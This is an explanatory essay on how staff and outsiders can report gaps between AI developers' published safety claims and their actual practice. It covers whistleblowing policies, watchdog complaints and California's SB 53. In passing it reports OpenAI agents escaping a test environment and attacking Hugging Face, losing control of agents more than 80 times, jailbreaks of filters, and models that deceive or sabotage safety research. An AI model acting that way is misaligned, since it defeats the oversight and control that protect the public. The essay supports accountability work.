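OpenAI's misconduct procedure includes most of what is missing from its safety procedure. The company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, and it checks for conflicts of interest before assigning the case. If the allegation is credible, an investigation team gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone violated a law or policy. The reporter gets an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. OpenAI may check on the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes for some kinds of case, such as retaliation.

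A breach of the Preparedness Framework belongs on this track if it violates a law or regulation, or if somebody *intentionally* violated an OpenAI policy on the safe development, testing or use of AI. If the engineer has a message in which a manager orders the filters turned off to speed up a project, the engineer is reporting misconduct, but if the cause is a configuration error, the engineer is reporting a safety concern.

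The engineer often can't know whether a colleague acted deliberately. Finding that out is one of the main purposes of an investigation, yet under OpenAI's definitions, whether an investigation takes place depends on the answer. OpenAI eases the problem somewhat by asking staff to report even when they are unsure whether something is misconduct. Even so, most of the discrepancies that have become public at any company look like mistakes or disputed readings of a rule, not deliberate violations.

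Disputes over what the framework requires, such as the one over the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, are especially awkward to report. A manager who sincerely held OpenAI's reading of the framework would not have violated the policy intentionally, even if that reading was wrong. An employee who disagreed would therefore have had to use the safety procedure, in which Compliance could close the matter by finding that the appropriate people had made the decision. A vaguer framework makes the track with investigators harder to reach, because it leaves more room for sincere misreadings.

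Breaking a safety promise, even by accident, might also be a legal violation if the promise is part of the framework that OpenAI must publish and follow under California's Senate Bill 53. It would then count as misconduct. OpenAI says staff can report breaches of that law to the state's attorney general, but it doesn't explain which procedure it follows when a report of a broken promise also counts as a report of misconduct. An engineer who wants an investigation would do well to mention the possible legal violation in the report.

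Two other rules could hinder a reporter. OpenAI counts taking its documents outside its IT system as theft, unless the law protects it, so an engineer who copies the filter settings to a personal laptop for safekeeping may be committing misconduct while reporting a safety concern. In the policy's section on misconduct, OpenAI also tells members of its extended workforce to report first to their own employer, unless the matter involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. A contractor at a data-labelling vendor might therefore report first to the vendor, which decides what to pass on to OpenAI and has a reason to avoid upsetting its client.

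At the end of a misconduct case, the investigator discusses the findings with partners such as HR and reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". The company may notify the board's Audit Committee, depending on how serious the allegations are. Management thus has a large say in the result on either track, though on the misconduct track an investigator collects evidence first.

### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's assessment of OpenAI

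AIWI reviewed OpenAI's first whistleblowing policy, a three-page document from 2024, and sent the company 13 recommendations. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the 13-page successor wholly or partly addresses eight of the recommendations, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. At the time, AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy of any leading AI company. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the recommendations, because OpenAI told AIWI that it had already begun the revision when it received them.

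The three critical improvements are a central role for Compliance in place of the legal department, a separate category for safety concerns, and deadlines. The first is a real gain, because OpenAI's 2024 version gave the legal department, whose duty is to protect the company, a large part in handling complaints. The other two look weaker from the engineer's position. AIWI welcomes the safety category because it makes clear what staff can report. It does, but reports in that category don't get a formal investigation. AIWI also describes the deadlines as if they applied to reports in general, but OpenAI sets them only for misconduct. An employee who reads AIWI's assessment and then reports a breach of the Preparedness Framework could expect an answer within 30 days, which OpenAI never promised.

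AIWI also lists what is still missing:

- OpenAI does not show how independent Compliance is from the legal department, HR or senior executives.
- A reporter who disagrees with the outcome has no appeal and no direct route to the board's Safety and Security Committee.
- OpenAI promises to obtain a reporter's consent before revealing their identity only in an appendix for the European Union.
- Nothing in the policy makes the ban on retaliation legally binding beyond what the law already requires.
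- OpenAI does not mention measuring how well the system works or reporting regularly on its use.

AIWI also found that OpenAI had left out several duties under California law, such as monthly updates to the person who reported. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI may do some of these things without having written them down. AIWI advocates for whistleblowers and called its assessment preliminary, but anyone can check most of its points against OpenAI's text. The lack of an appeal seems the most serious omission for reports of discrepancies. If a reviewer wrongly concludes that a published statement is accurate, the statement stands, and the employee who reported it can't ask anyone more senior to review the decision.

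### What other companies say their policies cover

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published full whistleblowing policies, so most of what outsiders know about the policies comes from the companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute. The institute asked which concerns each policy explicitly covers, and one option was misleading communications about AI capabilities or "discrepancies between public claims and internal practices".

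In the 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and Google DeepMind selected that option. OpenAI selected only the other four, which included violations of its safety framework and pressure to compromise safety standards. xAI selected only violations of laws and regulations, and Z.ai declined to answer. A year later, Anthropic and Meta selected the option, and OpenAI again did not. Google DeepMind and Z.ai replied that nothing had changed since the previous year.

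| Company | Discrepancies explicitly covered, 2025 | Discrepancies explicitly covered, 2026 | Policy score in 2026, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | "No changes" | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Not selected | Not selected | 5.4 |
| Meta | No answer | Yes | 4.7 |
| xAI | Not selected | No answer | 1.0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No answer | No answer | 0.5 |
| Mistral | No answer | No answer | 0.5 |
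| Z.ai | Declined to answer | "No changes" | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | No answer | No answer | 0.0 |

OpenAI's omission would make little difference to the engineer, because missing filters are a safety concern however the policy is read. It would matter more in a case like the o1 system card. An employee who knew about the earlier checkpoint would have had a false impression to report but perhaps no obvious danger, and OpenAI defines a safety concern as one about a risk of harm. OpenAI also invites reports of misconduct it hasn't listed, so the employee could still have tried to report it, but without a specific line in the policy to cite.

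The other companies' answers are difficult to check. Anthropic presumably relies on its unpublished internal policy for discrepancies that don't break the RSP. In 2025, Google DeepMind cited Google's public code of conduct and several internal policies. Meta gives staff its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy but only summarises it for everyone else. It told the Future of Life Institute that the policy explicitly covers violations of its safety framework and that the company is still developing further procedures for reporting them. Under those procedures, every report would reach an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. If these executives also apply the framework, Meta will have the same difficulty Anthropic has with its RSO.

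Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all chose the strongest option on independence, which includes the authority to engage outside experts without approval. But when the institute asked where investigators get their technical expertise, none of the three selected "budget authority to engage external AI experts without requiring management approval". They may have the authority but no money set aside for it. All three said that they could consult their own AI experts, but only Anthropic said that it had such experts within the whistleblowing function.

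In 2025, OpenAI had no specific timelines for responding to staff reports. In 2026, it reported that it acknowledges reports within seven days and gives updates within 30. This is accurate for reports of misconduct, but OpenAI has published no such timelines for safety concerns, including breaches of the Preparedness Framework.

The Future of Life Institute rated 29 features of each policy in five categories, and the scores in the table are averages over those categories. A feature gets 0 if there is no information about it, so a low score may reflect secrecy more than a bad policy. xAI's score is based on answers it gave for an earlier edition, and Google DeepMind's is based largely on its own survey answers. It is odd that a company with no published policy scored the same as two that have published theirs. AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed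 Google among the bottom three.

The gaps between the top three scores mean very little. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for two-way anonymous reporting, though OpenAI's policy clearly describes it. Full marks there would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6. The institute also gave OpenAI 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but AIWI found no such process and the policy doesn't appear to describe one. Changing that score to 0 as well would return the average to its current value.

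Scores for individual features are more informative. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta scored 10 for protecting people who report suppressed safety results, inadequate disclosure of risk, or deception of evaluators, regulators or the public, while OpenAI scored 2. These categories come close to describing a discrepancy report. For the investigation process, OpenAI scored 6, Google DeepMind 5, Anthropic 3 and Meta 2. OpenAI leads here because it got full marks for its deadlines, but a report of framework noncompliance would not ordinarily benefit from them. No company scored above 0 for measuring whether its system works.

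### The campaign to publish the policies

In July 2025 AIWI began a campaign calling on AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The campaign now has more than 35 signatories. Its call, *AI Companies*, describes three levels of openness. At Level 0 a company discloses little more than the existence of a policy. At Level 1 it publishes the policy, including its scope, its investigation procedures and the rights of people who report. At Level 2 it also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as how many reports it received, what it corrected, and how many of the people who reported have since left.

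AIWI argues that employees can't rely on protections they haven't read, and that publishing a policy lets lawyers and researchers find gaps before they harm anyone. It sees no commercial harm in publishing, because a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets. Companies such as ASML, Heineken and ABN Amro publish theirs, and in a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics about their cases. AIWI accepts that publication doesn't guarantee that a policy is good or that managers will follow it.

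The argument about trade secrets seems right for the policies themselves. It is weaker for Level 2, at least at AI companies, because a useful account of a report about weapons filters might reveal how to evade them. Publishing only counts and general outcomes would avoid this. A company that received few reports might also worry that publishing these would identify the people who made the reports, but it could publish totals for several years at a time.

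Because OpenAI published its reporting policy, AIWI could compare the 2024 text with recognised standards and send the company specific criticisms, and outsiders could later see which criticisms the new text addressed. Nobody can do this for Google DeepMind or xAI. In December 2025, AIWI praised Anthropic as the first leading AI company to commit publicly to monitoring its own reporting system. AIWI said that publishing the results would take Anthropic to Level 2, which it believed no AI company had reached. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board should already contain much of the information needed for this.

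### Context and conflicts of interest

OpenAI handles safety concerns through ordinary discussion because, it says, evaluating and resolving them can be "a high context endeavor". This reasoning has merit. An engineer who sees a filter switched off may not know that everyone on the platform has been vetted, or that another team blocks the same requests at a different point. Whether a model has crossed a threshold for biological weapons depends on test results that specialists interpret differently. An HR investigator could do little with such a dispute, and researchers might argue less freely if any disagreement could become a formal case. OpenAI reasonably asks staff to accept that when a decision was well reasoned and properly debated, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".

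Investigators who need context can consult the people who have it without letting them decide the case. Fraud investigators, for example, rely on accountants who know the company's books, but they don't ask an accountant under suspicion to decide whether fraud occurred. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all said that their whistleblowing staff can consult internal AI experts in confidence, so a more independent investigator could do the same.

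Some reports also need much less context than others. With technical help, someone from another part of the company could establish in a few days whether the filters ran on a given platform in March and what the company had published by then. The company would then have to judge how dangerous any gap was and decide what to do about it. At OpenAI, Compliance begins with the decision and who made it. For reports of discrepancies, it would make more sense to establish the facts first and then pass them to the decision makers.

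The executives who receive these reports often have a stake in the outcome. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in this position, and so is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which may receive a concern about a launch when its own advice could be the subject of the complaint. This can distort the outcome even when everyone acts in good faith. People who recently judged a safeguard adequate tend to find evidence against it less convincing than a newcomer would, and admitting the mistake may delay a product or embarrass the company.

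Executives don't always act on that interest. Anthropic disclosed its own filter gap and raised its February rating, which presumably displeased the people who had approved the lower one. But this was the company's choice. Under its reporting rules, it could have fixed the filters, informed the board and published nothing through that process.

Of the two published systems, Anthropic's gives the engineer the firmer promise, because it includes an investigation, a written finding and an update to the board. OpenAI's has better deadlines and clearer steps, but mainly for people who allege misconduct. Neither gives the person reporting the right to have someone outside the company's management reconsider the result. OpenAI does tell staff that they can always go to an outside authority without notifying the company first, and an engineer who reports a discrepancy and is told that everything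 is in order may have to do that.

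## How outsiders can report a discrepancy

Most people outside an AI company can't use its staff reporting channels. They can write to the company, publish what they found, or go to a journalist or a regulator. Their access determines what they can report. Contractors and outside evaluators work with some of a company's internal systems, customers and users see only how a model behaves, and watchdog groups mostly compare published documents.

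### Contractors and evaluators

Contractors come closest to having the rights of staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both protect contractors who report, and presumably make them the same promises to respond that they make to employees.

A contractor also needs to know where to send the report. Anthropic has blanked out the hotline link and email address in the public copies of its noncompliance policy. When an earlier version of the policy was in force, an Anthropic employee wrote online that the hotline's web page was publicly accessible, so staff could file a report from a personal device or after leaving the company. If that is still true, any outsider who obtained the link could probably submit a report. But Anthropic wrote the policy for people who work for it or with it, and a member of the public couldn't count on an investigation. Hiding the link probably spares Anthropic a lot of spam,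 but a contractor whose employer never passed on the details has to ask somebody for them, which is awkward for a person who wants to stay anonymous.

Outside evaluators can notice things that contractors can't. Before OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it gave early access to government testers in the United States and Britain. Two private groups, Irregular and Apollo Research, tested what OpenAI's system card describes as a "near-final, representative version". Once the model was public, any of them could have rerun some of their tests to see whether the released version behaved like the one they had been given. The UK AI Security Institute had also tested the model with the model's cybersecurity filter on, so it could have checked whether the public filter was as strong. Evaluators who find a discrepancy normally have a contact at the company and can expect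 at least a conversation about it, though their contracts may limit whom else they can tell.

### Customers, researchers and users

A business that builds on a model can log every request and answer, so it can collect better evidence than most users have, but it can also misread that evidence. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, explains that the company's monitors send high-risk GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model. A security firm that found the model suddenly worse at its work might correctly suspect a swap but wrongly assume that OpenAI hadn't disclosed it. The obvious place for the firm to report a discrepancy is its account manager or customer support, and whether anyone has to answer depends on its contract.

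Independent researchers can use bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for finding faults. OpenAI's system card cites its bug bounty as one way the company expects to learn of and respond to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. But a successful jailbreak is rarely a discrepancy, because OpenAI doesn't claim that its safeguards are unbreakable. The same card reports that hired testers found six complete universal jailbreaks of the filter, and that the UK institute developed another in about ten hours. To contradict the card, a researcher would have to show something like the filter not running at all.

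It is unclear whether any developer expressly invites the public to report errors in its published safety status. A security team or a general safety address might well pass such a report to the right person, but without a stated commitment, the sender can't know who will read it or whether to expect an answer. Mowshowitz had this problem with his request about the o1 system card. A developer could easily fix this by including in every system card an address for corrections and a deadline for its reply.

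Ordinary users have the weakest claim to a reply, but there are many of them and they can post what they see. When users noticed in May 2025 that Grok's prompt had changed, xAI answered them within about a day, presumably because the posts were embarrassing. Such publicity works for faults that look strange in a screenshot, but it would do little for a user who suspected that a safety test had been run on the wrong version of a model.

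### Watchdog groups

Watchdog groups have time to read the documents closely and can question a company's press office. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and breaches of them, did this after Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode in February 2026. According to the group's newsletter, Model Republic, it asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, and a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had run further safety evaluations and that these supported the launch.

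Gemini 3.1 Pro came out seven days after the update, with a separate model card, and the Midas Project suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. If so, Google's first answer was wrong. The group got more information from Google by persisting, but it could not check either answer, and the timing of the Gemini 3.1 Pro release is weak evidence for its suspicion at best.

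### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

An outsider can report a discrepancy using documents alone, as The Midas Project did with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days of the release, the group alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards that its framework required at that level. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes these safeguards as protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its true abilities. OpenAI calls them safeguards against misalignment.

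The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability, and it adds no other condition. In the risks column, it explains that such a model is dangerous because, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to get around sandboxes or monitoring might leave OpenAI unable to track other risks. Long-range autonomy means, roughly, that a model can carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without a person directing it.

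The Midas Project argued that the High rating was enough to trigger the requirement. OpenAI had already interpreted the requirement differently in the system card published with the model. It wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model has both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

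OpenAI and the Midas Project largely agreed on the facts. OpenAI conceded in the card that it reviewed its staff's use of the model only afterward, and that this would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report at issue. The Midas Project could therefore make its case without a leak or an experiment, but the case depended on the apparent meaning of OpenAI's framework being the correct one.

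The Midas Project has the better case on the wording. OpenAI limited the requirement to large-scale internal deployment and could have added autonomy in the same line if it had wanted a second limit. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him, and Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler reached the same conclusion. OpenAI's reading still has some basis, because the safeguards are meant to reduce the risk in the neighbouring column, which OpenAI describes as arising together with autonomy.

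In a second table in the framework, OpenAI lists a "misalignment" safeguards report as a potential response to long-range autonomy, which supports its own reading. But it states the trigger as High or Critical capability in any tracked category, which supports its critics' reading.

OpenAI's interpretation also moved the argument to whether the model had long-range autonomy, which is much harder to settle. The company acknowledges that it has no robust test for this and that it relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, and on its own experts' judgement. The evidence in the card is mixed. OpenAI writes that the model's results in simulated attacks suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's testers saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But it solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of planning and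 carrying out multi-stage attacks. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the model *had* such autonomy.

No regulator is known to have ruled on the complaint. A representative of California's attorney general told Nolan that the office could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. OpenAI said it had complied with the state's law, and promised in the system card to make the framework's meaning more explicit in future versions. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Experts then told Fortune that the company still lacked safeguards that a High rating should trigger, this time for GPT-5.6. Escaping from a sandbox is one of the dangers described in the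 disputed row, so the incident makes the requirement look well chosen, but it isn't evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same five months earlier.

California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but the suit centres on the Hugging Face attack. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state served a subpoena in October, and its complaint cites OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the claims. Unlike the Midas Project in February, the state had a victim to point to and the power to demand records.

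### Clearer promises and their limits

In September the Midas Project made a second complaint, which relies less on interpretation. In May OpenAI had also published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework commits OpenAI to giving every new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no tiers.

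Anyone can read the cards and confirm that the tiers are missing. OpenAI answered that it was confident of its compliance, that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit specific regulations. This doesn't explain where the tiers are. OpenAI may have assigned them internally without publishing them, which an outsider can't check. If it did, the remaining question is whether it had promised to publish them.

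Even a numerical limit can be disputed. xAI said in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Model Republic, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. The number still helped, because critics could cite an exact figure and xAI had to defend an exception it had not written down.

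Outsiders can also complain about a vague commitment before it has to be applied to a model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post from April 2025, ten months before the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, calls the standard for High safeguards "super vague" and complains that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough. Clarifying the autonomy condition would not answer this criticism, because even if OpenAI had accepted that it needed the misalignment safeguards, the two sides could still have argued about whether a given set was sufficient.

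When California's law was still a bill, Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* predicted that catching a violation would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. The Midas Project made both of its complaints without an insider, but it could do so only because OpenAI had published the relevant facts or visibly left them out. If OpenAI had written in the card that its internal safeguards were adequate, the group would have had nothing to compare.

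### What a usable report contains

Suppose a security firm uses GPT-5.3-Codex through two cloud services and finds that one answers requests that the other blocks. The firm suspects that OpenAI's cybersecurity filter is off on the first service. It needs to report enough detail for OpenAI to check this without a long correspondence, and for somebody else to judge OpenAI's answer.

The report should start with the exact claim and its date. OpenAI's statement in the system card that an "always-on monitoring system" watches the model's traffic is specific enough to check, while "OpenAI says its models are safe" is too vague. The report should quote the sentence, name the document and its version, and explain why the claim covers the service in question. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute suggests quoting the surrounding text as well, because a condition on the claim may appear in the next column.

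The firm should also save a copy of the page, since companies edit their websites. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks such changes, stores dated copies of OpenAI's page about its Frontier Governance Framework. It stores each copy with a hash, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters the text. It recorded that by 4 September OpenAI had removed a link to an article about the Hugging Face incident and added one to a safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. That edit looks harmless, but in a dispute the firm could use the same record to show whether a safety claim was on the page on a particular day. A copy held by a third party is more convincing than a screenshot, which the firm could have altered.

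The report should then give the model's full version name, the service and type of account the firm used, and the time of each request. OpenAI needs these details to find the requests in its logs. The report should also include the complete prompts and answers, the settings, and the number of attempts, including those that the filter blocked. If the prompts are dangerous, the firm should send them privately and describe them only in general terms elsewhere.

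The firm then has to deal with innocent explanations, several of which are in the system card. OpenAI allows vetted customers to make requests that it restricts for others, so the two accounts may have different permissions. The filter also caught only 77.8% of the user prompts it should have caught in a deliberately difficult set of examples, so a few answers that slip through are no evidence that it is off. The firm could send the same varied set of prompts through both services from accounts with equal permissions and compare the results statistically. It should disclose any explanation it can't rule out, because OpenAI's staff will think of it anyway and the report will be harder to dismiss if the firm raises it first.

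### How software disclosure differs

Security researchers have an established way of reporting flaws in ordinary software, called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair (often 90 days), and then publishes. Companies sometimes respond slowly or badly, but the two sides seldom argue for long about whether the flaw exists, because the finder can usually reproduce it on their own copy of the program and send instructions that let the maker do the same.

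The security firm in the example has no copy of GPT-5.3-Codex or its filter, which both run on computers that OpenAI or its partners control. The model may answer the same prompt differently the next time, and OpenAI could repair the filter, deliberately or in a routine update, before anyone repeats the test. If OpenAI then replied that the filter had been on throughout, the firm could show its logs but could not rerun the February system.

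The US government's testers used GPT-5.3-Codex to find new bugs in other companies' software, and OpenAI says the testers will responsibly disclose them. Those companies can check the reports themselves. But if the testers had suspected that the version of the model they tested differed from the one on sale, they would have needed OpenAI's records to be sure, though the model's behaviour could have given them some evidence.

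Outsiders can also base a complaint on documents. Anyone can repeat the Midas Project's comparison of a framework with a system card, for free and even years later, so its evidence is as easy to recheck as a reproducible bug. But nobody had the authority to decide what the framework required. Software disclosure seldom needs such a person, because a program that reveals a password to a stranger is faulty on any reading of its manual.

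The two kinds of discrepancy also need different amounts of secrecy. People who find software flaws keep them private at first because publishing them helps attackers. For the same reason, a reporter who finds a weapons filter off on one service should give the developer time to switch it on before going public. Publicly reporting a missing risk tier or a benchmark run on the wrong version doesn't help attackers, and waiting mainly gives the company time to edit the page.

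In software, the prospect of publication also puts pressure on the maker, because readers can test the flaw themselves. An outsider whose only evidence is logs has less leverage, because the company can deny the account and few readers could tell who was right. AI developers could make such reports easier to check by attaching a short record to every answer, stating which model version produced it and which filters ran. Customers would still be relying on the developer's word, but they would have a specific, dated statement to compare with the system card.

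## Reporting to governments, and what the law protects

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in June 2024 asking for a right to warn the public about AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts their complaint that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, and the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. Anyone who wanted to report a discrepancy had a similar problem, because a developer that promised to run a filter and left it off had probably broken no law unless it had also deceived customers or investors.

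A legislature can solve much of this problem by requiring developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and by forbidding them to misstate whether they do. It doesn't have to decide how safe a model must be, because each developer still writes its own framework. Breaking the framework becomes unlawful, so general laws that protect people who report lawbreaking also protect people who report the breach. California took this approach in 2025.

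### What California forbids

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties that matter here fall on large frontier developers, which also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Outsiders often don't know how much computing power a company has used. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, could identify only OpenAI as a large frontier developer from public information. The list is probably longer by now, but employees at some companies may still have to find out whether the law applies to their employer.

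A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Whenever it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, which can be part of a system card.

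No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it follows its framework. The ban isn't limited to formal documents, so it seems to cover interviews as well as system cards. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk could therefore easily cover a false claim about a filter against biological weapons, but it would not cover an inflated coding score.

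The ban exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators added this exception late, in amendments that also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. It could matter a great deal in a case like Anthropic's February 2026 report, which rated the company's risk as very low while its filters were off on the contractor platforms. The people who wrote the report may well have believed the filters were on. Whether that belief was reasonable would depend on what they had checked.

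The good-faith exception applies only to statements. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a penalty even if it sincerely misread the framework. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, good faith might excuse OpenAI's statement that it had complied, but a court that agreed with the Midas Project's reading of the framework could still find that OpenAI had violated it.

It isn't always clear which of a company's documents the law requires it to follow. OpenAI, for example, has both its Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for legal purposes. The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for handling catastrophic risk, which seems broad enough to include both. A company could argue that only the document it published for legal purposes counts. An employee who can choose which promise to cite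 is probably safer citing one that appears in both documents.

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The law doesn't specify how to count violations when a filter stays off for eleven months, which could greatly change the total. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes that private parties can't sue a developer for noncompliance, though employees can sue over retaliation.

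### Covered employees and the internal channel

SB 53 gives additional rights to a "covered employee", meaning one who is responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include the theft of a model that leads to injury or loss of property, and a model's use of deception to evade its developer's monitoring, if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. LawAI notes that the definition could cover everyone who works on information security, since they help to prevent theft, or only the few people who handle catastrophic risk. A court may have to decide. Developers must notify covered employees of their rights, either once a year in writing or through a notice at work, which may help employees tell whether they are covered.

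Contractors aren't covered, because legislators removed them from the whistleblower rules in the same late amendments. Most of the people who might have noticed the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms would therefore have had no protection under SB 53. LawAI thinks contractors who work full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that they are employees. Outside evaluators get no protection either, although developers rely on them for safety tests.

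Covered employees can report that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk. They can go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. A developer may not punish them for reporting or make them sign a contract that prevents it. They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but it doesn't have to turn out to be true.

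Large developers must also give covered employees an internal channel for reporting anonymously. The developer must update the reporter every month on the status of its investigation and what it has done. This wording implies that the developer will investigate, which OpenAI's published procedure for safety concerns doesn't promise. At least once a quarter, the developer must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter has accused.

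This gives a reporter more than most companies promise in their policies, but it has gaps. SB 53 requires a "reasonable" process without specifying who runs it, so the company could give the job to its own lawyers or to an executive who approved the disputed statement. Nothing expressly forbids the company from trying to identify the reporter. LawAI also notes that employees can use the channel if they act in good faith, but need reasonable cause to be protected against retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly founded suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and fired them.

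### Two employees in San Francisco

Suppose a large developer states in a system card that a filter against biological weapons runs on every service that offers its newest model. Three months later, an engineer on the safeguards team sees in the settings that the filter is off for one cloud service. A sales employee learns the same thing from a customer who has tested it. Both employees work in San Francisco, and the engineer is a covered employee under any reading of the definition.

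SB 53's own whistleblower protections don't cover the sales employee, but it leaves in place section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a violation of law. Under SB 53, a company now violates the law if it misstates a safeguard or breaks its safety framework. LawAI considers this SB 53's main success, because it lets employees correct a company's statements about frontier safety for the first time, though only by reporting to the authorities.

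| | Safety engineer | Sales employee |
|---|---|---|
| Can report a false statement or a broken framework | Yes | Yes, under the general law |
| Can report a catastrophic danger where no law has been broken | Yes | No |
| Recipients outside the company | Attorney general or a federal authority; for a violation, any government agency | For a violation, any government or law enforcement agency |
| Recipients inside the company | A superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate | The same, for a violation |
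| Anonymous channel with monthly updates | Guaranteed | Probably open for reporting violations, but the company may dispute it |
| Protection for telling a journalist or customer | None stated | None stated |
| If the company retaliates | Can sue | Can sue |

The two employees' positions differ most if the company has broken no rule. This could happen if the system card was accurate when published and the framework promises only "appropriate safeguards". The engineer can still report the danger, but must judge whether a missing filter could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in one incident, which is hard even for a specialist. LawAI worries that this high threshold will discourage reporting. The sales employee needs a reasonable belief that the company violated the law.

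The wording of the sales employee's report therefore matters, because an email that says only "this seems dangerous" might not count as reporting a violation. It would be safer to quote the sentence from the system card, describe what the customer found, and say that the statement appears to be false and may violate SB 53. The employee doesn't need to know whether the people who wrote the card acted in good faith, which would be hard for someone in sales to find out.

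An internal report can also weaken the company's later defence. Before the engineer speaks up, executives may reasonably believe that the filter is on. If they read the report and then publish another document with the same claim, they will find it much harder to claim good faith. Both employees should therefore put their reports in writing and date them. It is less clear whether leaving the old system card online counts as a new statement.

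Neither of them can safely tell the customer. If the customer asks whether the filter is on, the sales employee might have to choose between answering falsely and revealing information the company considers confidential. SB 53 doesn't address this situation, and reporting to a government agency doesn't entitle the employee to tell anyone else.

If the company fires the engineer, the engineer must first show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. LawAI finds that the same burdens of proof would apply to the sales employee's case under the general law. Either employee can ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues. Under SB 53, the court must consider whether the firing would discourage other covered employees from speaking up. The state can also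 fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation, but that is trivial for a company of this size, and a lawsuit by the employee is the greater deterrent.

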